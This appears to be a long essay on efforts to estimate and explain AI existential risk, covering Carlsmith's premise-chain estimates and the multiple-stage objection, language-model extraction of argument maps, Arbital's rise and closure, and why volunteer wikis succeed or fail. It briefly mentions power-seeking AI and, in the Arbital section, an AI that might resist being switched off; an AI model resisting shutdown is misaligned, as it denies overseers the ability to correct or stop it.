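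The individual premises are more informative than the totals. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer at an AI research team both arrived at a total of about 2%. Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of becoming feasible by 2070, but thought that trillion-dollar damage would be 95% likely if the earlier premises held. The engineer's figures for the same two premises were 90% and 10%. Almost any news about AI progress should therefore make their totals diverge, though a survey of totals alone would have shown them as agreeing. Thorstad's total is tiny mostly because Thorstad gave 0.1% to the difficulty of alignment and 0.5% to the permanent loss of human power, while Carlsmith gave each 40%.

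In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions. The group gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith had (80%, 90% and 58%) and the last three much lower ones (25%, 5% and 40%). Its overall figure was 1%, although its figures for the six premises multiply to only 0.2%. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because summaries of separate answers need not multiply to the summary of the totals, but nobody can calculate the group's overall figure from its figures for the premises. Carlsmith lowered his estimate somewhat and said that the written arguments hadn't moved him much.

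### The objection to long chains

Multiplying enough middling probabilities gives a small number, whatever the subject. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

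Yudkowsky blames several habits. People avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome. The subtlest mistake is to judge a late stage without fully imagining a world in which all the earlier stages have happened.

A made-up example shows how much that can matter. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true if it is hard, and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the real chance that all six are true is about 27%, nearly all of it from the case where alignment is hard. If the first premise is true, alignment is much more likely to be hard, so the second premise then has an 82% chance. If both are true, the third has an 89% chance, and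 the later ones, given all those before them, have about 90%. Many people would hesitate to write down several such confident figures in a row.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares suspected that Carlsmith's estimate was mostly a product of this effect. He argued that reasonable-looking doubt about each premise pulls the estimated probability of an argument with *n* premises towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three premises and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares then tested himself and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

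Carlsmith anticipated this problem. His report includes a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. This is a weak check, because he was used to the longer version and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. His better reply is that some conclusions do need several separate things to be true. He thinks the case for catastrophe needs at least three: advanced AI arrives, aligning it is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. A good set of premises should also include, as a separate premise, whatever links the steps, such as how competently governments and companies respond.

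Soares wanted someone to list the requirements for survival as well. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. These were not his own estimates. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three, so this list also builds in its conclusion. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing alternative routes can mislead in the same way. Ten independent routes to disaster, each given a 10% chance, add up to a 65% chance of disaster.

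The objection identifies a real error, but that error explains little of the gap between 5% and 77%. Doubling the number of premises lowered Soares's estimate by eight percentage points. In the three-premise version, he and Carlsmith differ by 60 points on whether alignment is much harder than building something dangerous but attractive, and by 75 on whether disaster follows if it is. Multiplying the probabilities is sound if each one assumes the earlier premises, because the product is then the chance that all of them hold. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that the best forecasters in a large prediction tournament broke questions into stages all the time. Others complained that the word "fallacy" lets people dismiss such estimates without finding the mistake.

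### Mapping by machine

In the thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to use language models to build these models. Meyer estimates in the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* that MTAIR's manual method took 200 to 400 expert-hours per argument.

Meyer's system uses a language model to turn a text's claims into an indented outline in ArgDown, a plain-text notation for arguments. ArgDown normally places reasons under the claims they support, but Meyer uses it to place causes under their effects. The system then adds probabilities in an extended notation called BayesDown, and ordinary software turns the file into a Bayesian network that users can explore on screen.

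Meyer reports that this method extracted complex arguments such as Carlsmith's in minutes, while extracting them by hand took weeks. The thesis abstract describes the extraction as imperfect and its validation as preliminary, and gives no error rate.

Errors in the thesis show why somebody still has to compare the output with the original. The chapter's list of Carlsmith's premises, which it credits to MTAIR's version, isn't the one he published. It begins with transformative AI "this century" instead of APS systems by 2070, and its probabilities are 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. These multiply to 6.4%, although the chapter gives 5%. The probabilities in a sample BayesDown file are also inconsistent. It lists a 5% chance of catastrophe, but its 20% chance that humans lose power and 95% chance of catastrophe if they do together imply at least 19%. A simple program could catch these numerical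 errors. The wrong premises are more dangerous, because a reader who hasn't read Carlsmith's report would have no reason to doubt them.

A person also has to decide which claims are correlated. Meyer starts by treating claims as independent unless the network links them, then looks for places where that assumption changes the answer and adds correlations there. In *Discussion*, another chapter of the thesis, Meyer argues that an explicit model with known gaps is often more useful than an informal attempt to capture every dependency. That is reasonable if someone later fills the important gaps. Otherwise, the software will repeat the error in the invented case above much faster than a person could.

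### Who used the models

Carlsmith's short chain of premises has been used more widely than the large maps. Anyone can assign probabilities to its six premises without a licence or training, and reviewers and superforecasters did so. Other writers used his outline without the numbers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, matches its own claims to his premises in an appendix.

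*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* also builds Carlsmith's premises into a live Analytica model and adds probability distributions, so users can enter a range where he gave a single figure. People who discussed the model wanted outside evidence, such as market interest rates, to count as much as the model's own estimate. They also agreed with Soares that the chain of premises leaned towards optimism, but the write-up of their feedback advises against simply replacing it with a pessimistic one.

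More than thirty later posts and comments, including reading lists, annual reviews of research and other mapping projects, link to Cottier and Shah's diagram. MTAIR was intended to help people choose between research agendas, but it has most clearly influenced other modellers, including Meyer. Much like MTAIR's second stage, *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* looks for ways to put numbers on experts' informal models of how AI will affect society.

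Some newer work starts with narrower risks. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* uses cyberattacks as its main example. It divides them into scenarios, then estimates how often attackers attempt each one, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they would do. Experts judge how much AI helps attackers at each point, and its model adds up the expected damage per year. Companies and governments already record attacks and losses, so researchers can check some of these estimates within a year or two, while they may be unable to check a forecast of catastrophe by 2070 for decades.

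## Teaching through linked explanations: Arbital

An argument map is most useful to people who already understand the claims in it. Someone who has never encountered instrumental convergence can't sensibly give it a probability, however good the software is. Yudkowsky designed Arbital to start with such readers, first teaching them the concepts they lacked and only later helping them argue.

Alexei Andreev, the programmer who built the site, describes the plan in *Arbital postmortem*. It had five parts, which the team meant to tackle in roughly this order:

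- Explanations: pages that each teach one concept, in a sequence that suits the reader.
- Debate: blogs and comments, with a central place for each discussion.
- Notifications: messages about new replies, new articles and proposed edits.
- Rating: a way to tell which pages and comments are good, even when people try to game it.
- Karma: a score for each user that affects what they can do on the site.

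Andreev thought solving the first problem might make Arbital the next Wikipedia, and solving the fourth might let it replace review sites such as Yelp. The order of the problems mattered because Arbital needed writers at the start of the list, before it reached the problems that offered them most of their rewards.

### Requisites and paths

On Arbital, a requisite is a concept that a page teaches or that its reader must already know. Arbital stored each requisite as "not known", "known" or "wanted" for each reader. New readers started with everything marked "not known" and could change this by answering a short questionnaire, working through a page that taught the concept, or ticking a box at the bottom of a page, as Andreev (2015) explains in *Arbital features*.

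The software used these records to put together a reading path. Suppose a reader wants to know why an AI might resist being switched off. The page on that subject requires instrumental convergence, and the page on instrumental convergence requires the idea of a system with goals, which this reader has already marked as known. The example is invented, but the steps come from Arbital's own guide to paths:

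1. List the concepts the reader wants. Here there is one, resistance to shutdown.
2. Remove any that the reader already knows.
3. For each concept that remains, find a page that teaches it.
4. Look up what those pages require and go back to step 2. This adds the page on instrumental convergence, but not the one on goals.
5. Sort the pages so that each concept comes before the pages that need it.

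The reader gets two pages instead of the whole of the Sequences.

The method depended on writers listing requirements honestly and completely. If two pages taught the same concept, the software treated them as interchangeable and, other things being equal, picked the one with fewer requirements. If a writer forgot to list a requirement, the software was therefore more likely to pick that page, and its readers were more likely to get stuck. The guide advised the writer whose page was passed over to add the missing requirement to the other page. If two pages each required the other, the software broke the loop arbitrarily. It also accepted any order that met the requirements, even if one page followed awkwardly from the last.

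### One reader's path through Bayes' rule

Arbital's showpiece was a guide to Bayes' rule, the law of probability for revising a belief given new evidence. *Bayes' rule* opens by asking readers which of four descriptions fits them best.

| What the reader wants | Length of the path |
|---|---|
| A basic theoretical and practical understanding | 3 pages |
| The basics, quickly, with algebra | 1 page |
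| The basics, plus why people consider the rule so important | 8 pages |
| Everything | 12 pages |

The eight-page path begins with a nurse who is testing students for an imaginary illness called Diseasitis. In *Frequency diagrams*, Soares (2016) asks the reader to picture 100 students, of whom 20 are ill. The test turns a tongue depressor black for 90% of the ill students (18) and 30% of the healthy ones (24). So 42 students have a black tongue depressor, and 18 of them, or about 43%, are ill. The page ends with the promise of a faster way to solve the problem, because the next page on the path contains one. Readers who reach the page without following the path see a link instead.

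The next page is *Waterfall diagrams and relative odds* (Yudkowsky, 2016). It replaces the students with a red stream and a blue stream, the blue one four times as large, which run down a waterfall and partly drain away on the way. Doubling both streams wouldn't change the colour of the pool at the bottom, so only the ratios matter. In *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016), the third page, this becomes a formula:

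prior odds × relative likelihoods = posterior odds

(1 : 4) × (3 : 1) = (3 : 4)

There is one ill student for every four healthy ones, and an ill student is three times as likely to turn the tongue depressor black. So among students who turn it black, there are three ill students for every four healthy ones, which again means 43% are ill. The formula also covers a negative test. Only 10% of ill students test negative, against 70% of healthy ones, so the odds become (1 : 4) × (1 : 7) = (1 : 28), and a student who tests negative has about a 3.4% chance of being ill.

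The third page also varies by path. Where it mentions the strength of evidence, readers on the 12-page path see "More on this later", because a later page on their path covers the subject. Readers on the eight-page path don't get that page, so they see a link to a separate article. Near the end, both groups see congratulations and a note that the path continues with implications of the rule. On the 12-page path, the note adds that additional forms are coming. The eight-page path then has five more pages, including one on why extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and ends with an invitation to help write more mathematics.

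This worked, but the writers had to improvise a good deal. The guide recorded the four answers with two switches, one for wanting the different forms of the rule and one for wanting its implications. It recorded readers who asked for speed as wanting the forms but not the implications, so readers who wanted the forms without the implications, but at a gentle pace, could not choose that. The writers had also typed out the list of pages for each path in advance. On the closing page, someone noted that Arbital was marking the proof of the rule as a requisite when it should have marked only a technical understanding of it.

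Text that changes with the reader is also hard for other people to edit. One reader suggested a change to the third page and accidentally made the hidden instructions visible. That reader had started in the middle and wondered whether an earlier page defined the notation. Another wanted the page to explain what odds were. A book's author can explain such things in an earlier chapter, but many people reach a web page from a link or a search and never see the page before it.

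### From private test to closure

Yudkowsky pitched the idea to Andreev in the summer of 2014, and Andreev turned it down. In January 2015, after failing to find a better company idea, Andreev changed his mind. He thought that at worst he would make a tool useful only to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code. When Andreev showed people an early version that April, they told him it seemed interesting but perhaps not for them. Later that year Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page document describing the project and why it was needed.

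At the end of 2015 they opened a private test version to MIRI, but for many months Yudkowsky was the only person there who used it, and others took it up slowly. Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April 2016, and the team turned from AI safety to mathematics. They still mainly wanted to explain AI safety, but they feared that a site devoted to it, with most of the text written by one man, would never win general trust.

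Arbital's team recruited writers, held a writing party and ran a chat channel, which brought in the site's dozen or so regular contributors. *Author's guide to Arbital* (Andreev, 2016) explained that anyone with an account could write a page, but that it would stay unlisted until the site's mathematics community had reviewed it. Even at its height, Arbital got most of its readers from *Bayes’ Theorem*, an older essay signed by Yudkowsky, where a notice urged them to read Arbital's guide to the subject instead.

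In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. By then the team could see that things were going badly. It relied on Yudkowsky to decide what to build and how, but he wasn't in the office every day and often overruled the others when they tried something else. The other three took over the decisions and, after about a month of deliberation, moved from explanations to debate.

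They built the new version around claim pages, each holding one proposition on which readers recorded a probability or a degree of agreement. In Andreev's earlier examples, "Vitamin D helps prevent cancer" gets a probability, because it is true or false whatever people want, while "Countries with unstable currencies should switch to Bitcoin" gets a degree of agreement. Voters' names were visible, and anyone could see where people mostly agreed and where they didn't. Likes were separate, so a reader could like a careful post while rejecting its conclusion. The plan was for people to blog on Arbital and make a page for each claim they discussed, which other bloggers could then reuse.

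Vague wording caused trouble. One early user pointed out that "many" in a claim might mean 5 or 500, so he learned little from other people's votes. The team also admitted people only a few at a time. Since nobody was now in sole charge of the product, the team spent a long time discussing small details.

Early in 2017 Andreev burned out and took a month off to play video games. He came back convinced that although almost everybody wanted better debate online, very few people would work for it. Rogstad and Zolayvar, who wanted to carry on with the existing plan, left. Andreev spent the rest of the year on a blogging platform that he hoped mathematicians would use, burned out again, and gave it up.

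### Why thirty pages were too few

The team spent much of 2016 on requisites, and Andreev now thinks it should have stopped sooner. The team was trying to make about 30 pages work in just the right way, and with so few pages it couldn't settle its disagreements about the design.

The software could choose between explanations only if several pages taught the same concept. If each concept had three versions (say, one without algebra, one with algebra and one for mathematicians), 30 pages would cover only ten concepts, fewer than the number of pages on the longest Bayes path. Readers could also skip familiar material, but this would have been most useful to somebody who had learned a concept in one guide and needed it in another. The site had few polished guides, and new readers started with every concept marked "not known".

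Arbital also had few readers. Suppose 100 people a day had started the Bayes guide and split evenly between the four paths. The team would have needed about 390 readers each for the old and new versions of a path to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that raised the share who finished from 50% to 60%. At 25 readers a day, testing one change to one path would have taken a month.

People liked the guide, but Andreev couldn't tell whether the format had helped or whether Yudkowsky just wrote well. Giving some readers the same pages in a fixed order, without the questionnaire, would have been a fair test, but the postmortem mentions no such comparison. The team was also tuning the paths by hand, so even a clear success might not have carried over to untuned pages.

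Writing more pages would have solved most of these problems, but requisites made pages harder to write. If three earlier pages are optional, a writer has to allow for readers who have seen any of eight combinations of them. Andreev found such explanations very hard to write, and even harder when they had to form a coherent sequence.

### Competing diagnoses

Andreev published his account early in 2018, and Yudkowsky and many others replied in the comments. Together they gave at least five explanations, each implying a different remedy.

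| Diagnosis | Who made it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people would write explanations | Andreev | Attract bloggers who already have readers |
| The team built the product around one unusual author | Andreev | Find other users early and build for them |
| The site was hard to join and nobody promoted it | Readers | Open it up and link to it from popular places |
| The team never tested demand cheaply | Readers | Ask for articles before writing software |
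| No version was complete enough for users to judge | Yudkowsky | Finish the design, including rewards for writers |

The shortage of writers has the most evidence behind it, because it appeared twice. People were enthusiastic when the team described a site of intuitive mathematical explanations, but Andreev realised that they all wanted to read one and hardly any would spend the time writing it. The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan, for instance, said he would think about contributing but made only a few small edits. The team then met the same reluctance with claim pages, after changing the subject, the product and the person in charge. This doesn't show that nobody would ever write for such a site. Yudkowsky replied that his design would have provided incentives and that the team never built them. That is only partly right, since likes already gave authors karma, though authors could do little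 with it.

Yudkowsky was an unusual customer. Few people write explanations as long and intricate as his, and Andreev thought college textbook authors came closest. Andreev built private versions of the site for separate groups, and a question-and-answer system that nobody tested because the site had no users to ask questions. He joked that they would end up with a website only one person in the world could use. But the project slowed down after Yudkowsky stopped directing it, and Andreev still thought he would struggle to find a better website for writing explanations, largely because of all those features.

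Several readers thought that Arbital had hardly tried to attract anyone. One searched LessWrong and found no links to Arbital outside the LessWrong Wiki, although another remembered linking to it in a post. Someone else estimated that Yudkowsky could have had ten or a hundred times as many readers by sharing the best pages on Facebook once a month, and suspected that he was deliberately waiting until the product was finished. People who had followed the project for years wrote that they still didn't know what it was. Promotion would surely have brought more readers, which would have made the requisites easier to test, but it is less clear that it would have brought writers. Arbital had a dozen regular contributors, which is a lot for a site with 50 to 200 readers a day, probably because the team had approached people directly. Strangers would have been less willing.

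A reader with experience of start-ups listed some tests that would have taken little work. The team could have asked people for articles before building anything, or published one guide as a plain web page and counted how many readers signed up for more. Another reader noticed that the team kept seeing evidence against its main assumption, that many people would write, and spent a great deal of effort getting that evidence. Asking people for a finished page by Friday would probably have shown the team whether they would write, whereas asking whether they liked the idea would have misled it, because they did like it. Andreev's preferred test, showing people detailed drawings of each screen, seems closer to asking whether they liked the idea.

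Yudkowsky and Andreev had argued about this from the start. Andreev wanted a small product and quick feedback. Yudkowsky held that users don't know what they want and can't give meaningful feedback until they have used the product, and that he could bring in users once it was ready. After the company closed, he added that he had never expected the versions they released to attract many people, and had said so at the time. An incomplete tool can indeed fail because of what it lacks, but his view is almost impossible to test unless he says in advance which features would be enough. Andreev guessed that they had built about 15% of what the 55-page document described after following Yudkowsky's plan for a year and a half, a pace at which the whole design would have taken about ten years.

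The explanations also overlap, because the team wanted to finish the product before promoting it but had trouble finishing it with so few users to learn from. Andreev would now go after any users he could get. In 2015 he might have offered to host MIRI's small forum for technical research, whose members he already knew and who were writing anyway. That still seems the most convincing remedy, because it doesn't require anyone to take up a new habit. Andreev was surprised by how active the relaunched LessWrong was, and counted it as some evidence against his gloomier view of the community.

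### What became of the software and the writing

After the company closed, the website stayed online but slowly stopped working. By July 2019 a reader had found it unusably slow and copied its pages into plain files, which they shared as *Arbital Scrape*. Other readers hit a broken link after choosing a path through the Bayes guide. A mirror on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, kept the text readable but left out features such as voting on claims. By early 2025 nobody could register or log in on the original site.

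The pages that the LessWrong team took over in February 2025, with MIRI's help, included something like a quarter of a million words by Yudkowsky, mostly on subjects related to AI alignment. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, writers can use several of the rebuilt features on new pages:

- summaries that appear when a reader points at a link;
- red links to pages that nobody has written yet;
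- likes, and lenses, which are alternative versions of a page shown as tabs;
- claims with probabilities, much like a feature that LessWrong had once had itself.

Paths, prerequisites and page speeds took the most design work and set Arbital apart from an ordinary wiki, but the team imported them only in a limited, read-only form. They still appear on the old Arbital pages, but nobody can use them on new ones. Andreev had more or less expected this in 2018. When asked which features LessWrong might borrow, he said he missed link summaries and claims the most. He warned that automatically linking pages into a sequence would be hard, but thought that basically everything else could be separated from the rest.

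Editors have taken over from the software in guiding readers through the pages on AI. The LessWrong team picked about twenty that it found especially engaging and valuable, ordered them so that readers wouldn't miss any major prerequisite, and paid test readers to review the choices. Everyone gets the same list, whatever they already know, but making it took some judgement and a little money rather than years of programming.

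Some readers admired the writing well before the move. *Back to Basics* (2018) describes looking for Yudkowsky's old essay to send to a friend and finding the notice about Arbital. The post recommends the guide because it asked about the reader's experience, adapted to the answer and explained the same concept in several ways. This is one of the few pieces of evidence that readers noticed the format. In a comment on the postmortem, a parent wrote that the guide had taught them and their daughter to use Bayes' rule after they had given up on understanding it. Another commenter rated the AI pages above Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for giving people a concrete understanding of AI safety.

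LessWrong shows likes on the pages but not visits, so it is hard to tell how many people have read them since the move. Yudkowsky's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* has a score of 23, and the guide, which is on the same page, has 80. A like from an established user is worth several points, so these scores are not counts of people. Soon after the import, a member of the site's team said that much of the score on its concept pages came from himself and one colleague, who had gone through them together. The post that introduced the twenty or so selected pages has a higher score, 208, so LessWrong's regulars evidently think the pages are worth having. Someone was still editing the Bayes page in August 2025.

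## Getting people to write without pay

Qiaochu Yuan, the mathematician who made only a few small edits to Arbital, later explained why in a comment on *Arbital postmortem*. He was already explaining mathematics without pay on Math.StackExchange, where users post questions and vote on one another's answers, and he found writing there "if anything too easy and addictive".

When he answered a question on that site, he soon got votes and comments, often thanking him for a clear explanation. The question gave him a topic and showed him what the asker found confusing. On Arbital, as he understood it, he would have had to choose a topic himself and write for readers he knew nothing about, and he would have got no credit for helping them.

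Arbital's reading paths made this worse. If he wrote a few pages of somebody else's sequence, his readers would depend on earlier pages that he hadn't checked, and he would have to follow the other writer's approach even where he preferred his own. If he wrote the whole sequence, he would have to remember on every page what the reader had already seen. He would have found it easier to explain logarithms to three particular people, one after another, than to do either.

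This is one person's account, written well after Arbital's team asked him to contribute. Yuan also admitted that he had felt some pressure to be enthusiastic in 2016, which helps explain why the team's conversations with potential writers were so misleading.

### What a volunteer gains and pays

A former editor of the Lithuanian Wikipedia gave similar reasons for not editing the priority wiki, an earlier effective altruism site about which problems deserve the most attention. Nobody was likely to comment, and the editor wouldn't know who read the work or when. Even a reader who liked a page probably wouldn't notice who had written it, so the work wouldn't help the editor's career, and nobody would approach the editor about it at a conference. The EA Forum had none of these drawbacks. The editor wanted to do good but found that motive hard to rely on every day, and compared it to exercise,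 where people join a class to get fit and keep going partly because they would be ashamed to stop in front of everyone else.

The two accounts suggest roughly what a volunteer gets from each kind of writing, and what it costs them.

| Contribution | What the writer gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in a Wikipedia article | A large audience, and sometimes recognition from other editors | A few minutes, and the risk that someone will reverse it |
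| An answer on Stack Exchange | Votes and thanks, starting with the person who asked | Time to write it, on a topic that the question supplies |
| A forum post | A byline, votes, comments and a reputation among people the writer may meet | Choosing a topic, writing the whole piece and facing public criticism |
| A page on a specialist wiki | Mostly what the writer learns by writing it | Choosing a topic, reading widely, fitting in with other people's pages and risking reversal |

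Someone who knows enough to write a good wiki page about instrumental convergence could usually write a forum post about it in a similar time, under their own name. A wiki on AI risk therefore competes with the forums for the same few people and offers them less credit. Forum posts are not easy either, and Yuan said that having to choose a topic was part of what kept him from writing them on the relaunched LessWrong. But a forum can run on whatever people feel like writing about, while a wiki needs someone to write every missing page, including the dull ones.

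Few people watch a small wiki, so the risk that someone will reverse an edit is probably low, but few people will notice a good edit.

Learning is the only gain in the table that doesn't depend on having readers. A student who summarises a debate will understand it better even if nobody reads the summary. But newcomers to a subject learn the most this way, and if Olah and Carter are right, they are also the least able to explain it well.

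### Why Wikipedia drew writers

Wikipedia has most of the drawbacks that Yuan described, and one reader of the postmortem asked how it could work at all. Another guessed that it relies on a few people with unusual motives, and that there were fewer other places to write online when it started.

Benjamin Mako Hill's *Almost Wikipedia* (2013) compares Wikipedia with seven earlier attempts at a collaborative online encyclopedia in English, drawing on 11 interviews with their founders and some 3,000 pages of archives. The earliest, Interpedia, began in 1993, and two others, Everything2 and h2g2, were still running in 2011. Several had built lasting communities of volunteers, but none came near Wikipedia's size.

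Nieman Lab's *The contribution conundrum* (2011) reports four explanations from a talk he gave at Harvard:

- **Familiarity.** People already knew what an encyclopedia article looked like. Other founders wanted to find out what a reference work on the internet could be, which gave volunteers less to go on.
- **Attention to articles.** Wikipedia was the only one of the eight projects that didn't build its own software, so its founders could spend their time asking people for articles. GNUpedia had several people working on its infrastructure and nobody working on its articles. One founder had assumed that content was "the community's job. But there was no community."
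- **Ease.** Anyone could correct a sentence immediately and never come back.
- **Weak ownership.** Readers could hardly tell who had written an article, and Hill found that this led to more collaboration.

The 2013 paper keeps the explanations about familiarity, ease and ownership but drops the one about software. Arbital did badly on at least three of the original four. It was a new kind of reference work, its team concentrated on the software, and newcomers found its pages awkward to edit.

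Hill's explanations are plausible, but he compared only one great success with seven smaller projects, and the eight differed in many ways. Founders looking back on a failure may also blame it on whatever Wikipedia did differently. Some people who discussed his talk preferred a legal explanation. They thought h2g2 had suffered because its owners kept control of what volunteers wrote, and that Everything2's entries mostly had one author each because the site required no open licence. In *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia, Part II*, Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger also lists the open licence first among his reasons for Wikipedia's success, because it promised contributors that their work would always remain free to read. Someone else in the discussion suggested that people wrote encyclopedia articles more because the format was useful than because it was familiar.

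All eight projects may also be unusual. Hill's *Essays on volunteer mobilization in peer production* reports that the vast majority of attempts at this kind of collaboration never attract even a second contributor. According to Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2020), the rare successes tend to share a clear founding vision, a committed core of early participants, and strong norms about what counts as good work. Arbital had a clear vision and part of a committed core. It did better than most attempts because it attracted some regular writers, but it had too few to fill its pages.

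### Whether credit helps

Hill's finding about ownership seems to contradict Yuan and the Lithuanian editor, who both wanted credit. Andreev also thought people were especially unwilling to do extra work without their names attached.

The Lithuanian editor's experience explains much of this. Readers of the Lithuanian Wikipedia couldn't easily see who had written an article, but other editors could. Administrators checked the list of recent changes, and the wiki was small enough that they would notice a new contribution. Editors talked on discussion pages and in a Skype channel, and gave one another awards to display on their profiles. Each week the front page featured a new article, and the editor often tried to get their own article chosen. Page-view statistics showed that people were reading. The editor thought it was irrational to want to impress people they had never met, but wanted to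 anyway.

So a wiki can have weak ownership and still give its writers plenty of recognition. Weak ownership makes people more willing to change a page, and recognition from other editors makes them more willing to come back. A small new wiki usually has weak ownership but not recognition, because there are no other editors yet to admire anyone's work. The Lithuanian editor doubted that an EA wiki would ever grow large enough for awards and featured articles to make sense, and worried that if it did, these rewards would work too well and draw people away from more useful projects.

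Hill also thought that hiding authorship relieved people of the pressure to write something excellent. Wikipedia could then build articles from many small contributions, each a sentence or a paragraph long. This works well for a page about a town, where each new fact is useful by itself, but less well for an argument, where one bad edit can remove a step that the rest depends on, as happened on the EA Forum's page on instrumental convergence.

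A wiki that relies on small contributions also needs a large audience. Suppose that one page view in a thousand leads to an edit. A site with a billion views would get a million edits, while a specialist wiki with 65,000 views a year would get 65, or just over one a week. At any realistic rate, a small wiki has to depend on a few people who write a lot, and they may care much more about credit than somebody who corrects one sentence.

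### A specialist wiki that lasted

The nLab is a wiki about mathematics, physics and philosophy from the point of view of category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the relations between them. It began in November 2008 and was still active in 2026. Its subject is far more obscure than AI risk, so a small audience isn't enough on its own to make a wiki fail.

nLab describes itself as a group lab book, where researchers put notes from seminars and papers, summaries of known work and ideas for later. It says openly that its reasons are "ultimately selfish", since the founders set it up to make their own research easier. They hoped that passers-by would add something useful, and that the people who put most in would get most out. They also said that it was not a project for "the education and improvement of Humanity".

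Most of the obstacles in the table are therefore much smaller. A mathematician who needs a definition for a paper already has a topic. The mathematician is also the first reader and will want to look the definition up again, so nobody has to imagine what a beginner might find confusing. The site warns that many entries are only stubs and tells anyone who finds one in a pitiful state to improve it, so contributors can leave a page half-finished without embarrassment. The new home page text from May 2025, quoted in *nLab policy changes* (Birchfield, 2025), still tells people that a note they add may well prove useful to them too.

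The nLab also started with a community. Its founders already discussed the subject on a blog, the n-Category Café, and wanted somewhere to develop and index those discussions. New contributors are welcome if they will work with the existing material from the site's point of view, and the group asks people to leave if their work has little connection with everyone else's and gets in the way. A wiki about AI risk would have more trouble setting such a rule, because sceptics would have little reason to trust it unless it included people who reject the usual arguments.

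One person made most of the edits to the nLab in 2020. Williamson (2021) counted 10,441 edits to 4,055 pages that year. Urs Schreiber, one of the main contributors, made 6,978 of them, about 67%, or an average of 19 a day. Anonymous editors came next, with 460. In 2012 another contributor had told Schreiber that for many people he was the nLab. Still, everybody else together made 3,463 edits in 2020, more than nine a day, so the site would have stayed fairly active that year without him.

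The site has had little formal governance. According to nLab's *steering committee* page, a few regular contributors formed the committee in 2009 for decisions that somebody had to make, and it dissolved itself in June 2026 because the site no longer needed it. A technical board has also looked after the software and hardware. In 2017 the server was at Carnegie Mellon University, with support from a US Air Force research grant, so the writers didn't have to pay for hosting.

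The nLab does give its writers some credit, through pages Williamson added that list each author's contributions. But those pages came after the site was well established, so they can't explain why it survived its early years. It probably survived because its writers needed the notes themselves and one of them, Schreiber, was extraordinarily productive. Mathematics also suits this arrangement, because a correct definition from 2009 is still correct. A summary of how people expect AI to be dangerous might need rewriting every year, and a researcher who had already moved on would get little from rewriting it.

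### The EA Wiki

The EA Wiki tried to overcome the shortage of volunteers by paying one person to start the work. Several earlier attempts had stalled. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Forum, had published well-written articles as EA Concepts, but it prioritised other projects and never returned to the articles. The priority wiki hadn't taken off either.

In *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum* (2021), CEA's Aaron Gertler proposed building the wiki on the forum's existing tag pages. Hundreds of people visited the forum every day, and the lists of posts on those pages would keep growing by themselves. Gertler thought ten people might each write a small part of an article that none of them would write alone. Pablo Stafforini, an experienced Wikipedia editor with a grant for the project, started with about 150 one-sentence articles to give volunteers something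 to add to. He had tried writing about effective altruism on Wikipedia, but was disappointed with the results after a few months.

When an anonymous commenter asked how much volunteer time the wiki would need, Gertler guessed a bare minimum of 15 to 20 hours a month without paid staff. Pressed further, he estimated that a flourishing wiki might have 500 articles and need three hours a year for each, which comes to 125 hours a month, or nearly 30 people each giving an hour a week. The commenter had seen an employer's internal wiki stay useful only because maintaining it was part of people's jobs, and worried mainly that CEA would lose interest. Stafforini, who knew that most specialist wikis fail, estimated a 65% chance that he would either work on this one full-time for at least five years or find a suitable replacement.

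CEA tried to provide most of the rewards volunteers said they wanted. In April 2021 it began a month-long editing festival, offering at least a dozen prizes of $100 or more and promising to list every contributor by name. The organisers said they read every edit. They hoped people would get into the habit of editing and continue afterwards.

### The evaluation of December 2021

Stafforini's funders had asked for an outside evaluation of the wiki as part of the grant, and he helped commission it. The evaluator was sceptical of the project at first, having found the tags useful but hardly used the rest of the wiki.

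The wiki had received $51,200 in two grants, the first of $17,000 and the second of $34,200. Stafforini's salary took 55% of the second grant, and the rest paid for a research assistant. By September 2021 the wiki had about 115,000 words. Stafforini had written 65,000 of them, 32,000 came from EA Concepts, and volunteers had written 18,000, or 16%. The grants work out at about 45 cents a word, or 62 cents excluding the EA Concepts text. The evaluator considered this inexpensive for specialist writing.

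Volunteers had done little of the editing as well. The evaluator listed about 140 people who had taken part in the festival, with the number of wiki edits each had made:

| Editors among festival participants | Wiki edits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pablo Stafforini | 2,142 | 67% |
| Michael Aird | 734 | 23% |
| 34 other people | 299 | 9% |
| Everyone else, more than 100 people | 0 | 0% |

Two people made about nine in ten of the wiki's edits, and many of the other contributors had only added tags to posts. A main reason for the grant was to give newcomers an easy first project, but the people who did edit were mostly experienced forum users. The evaluator doubted that much would be lost without the wiki, because the same people could write posts and comments instead.

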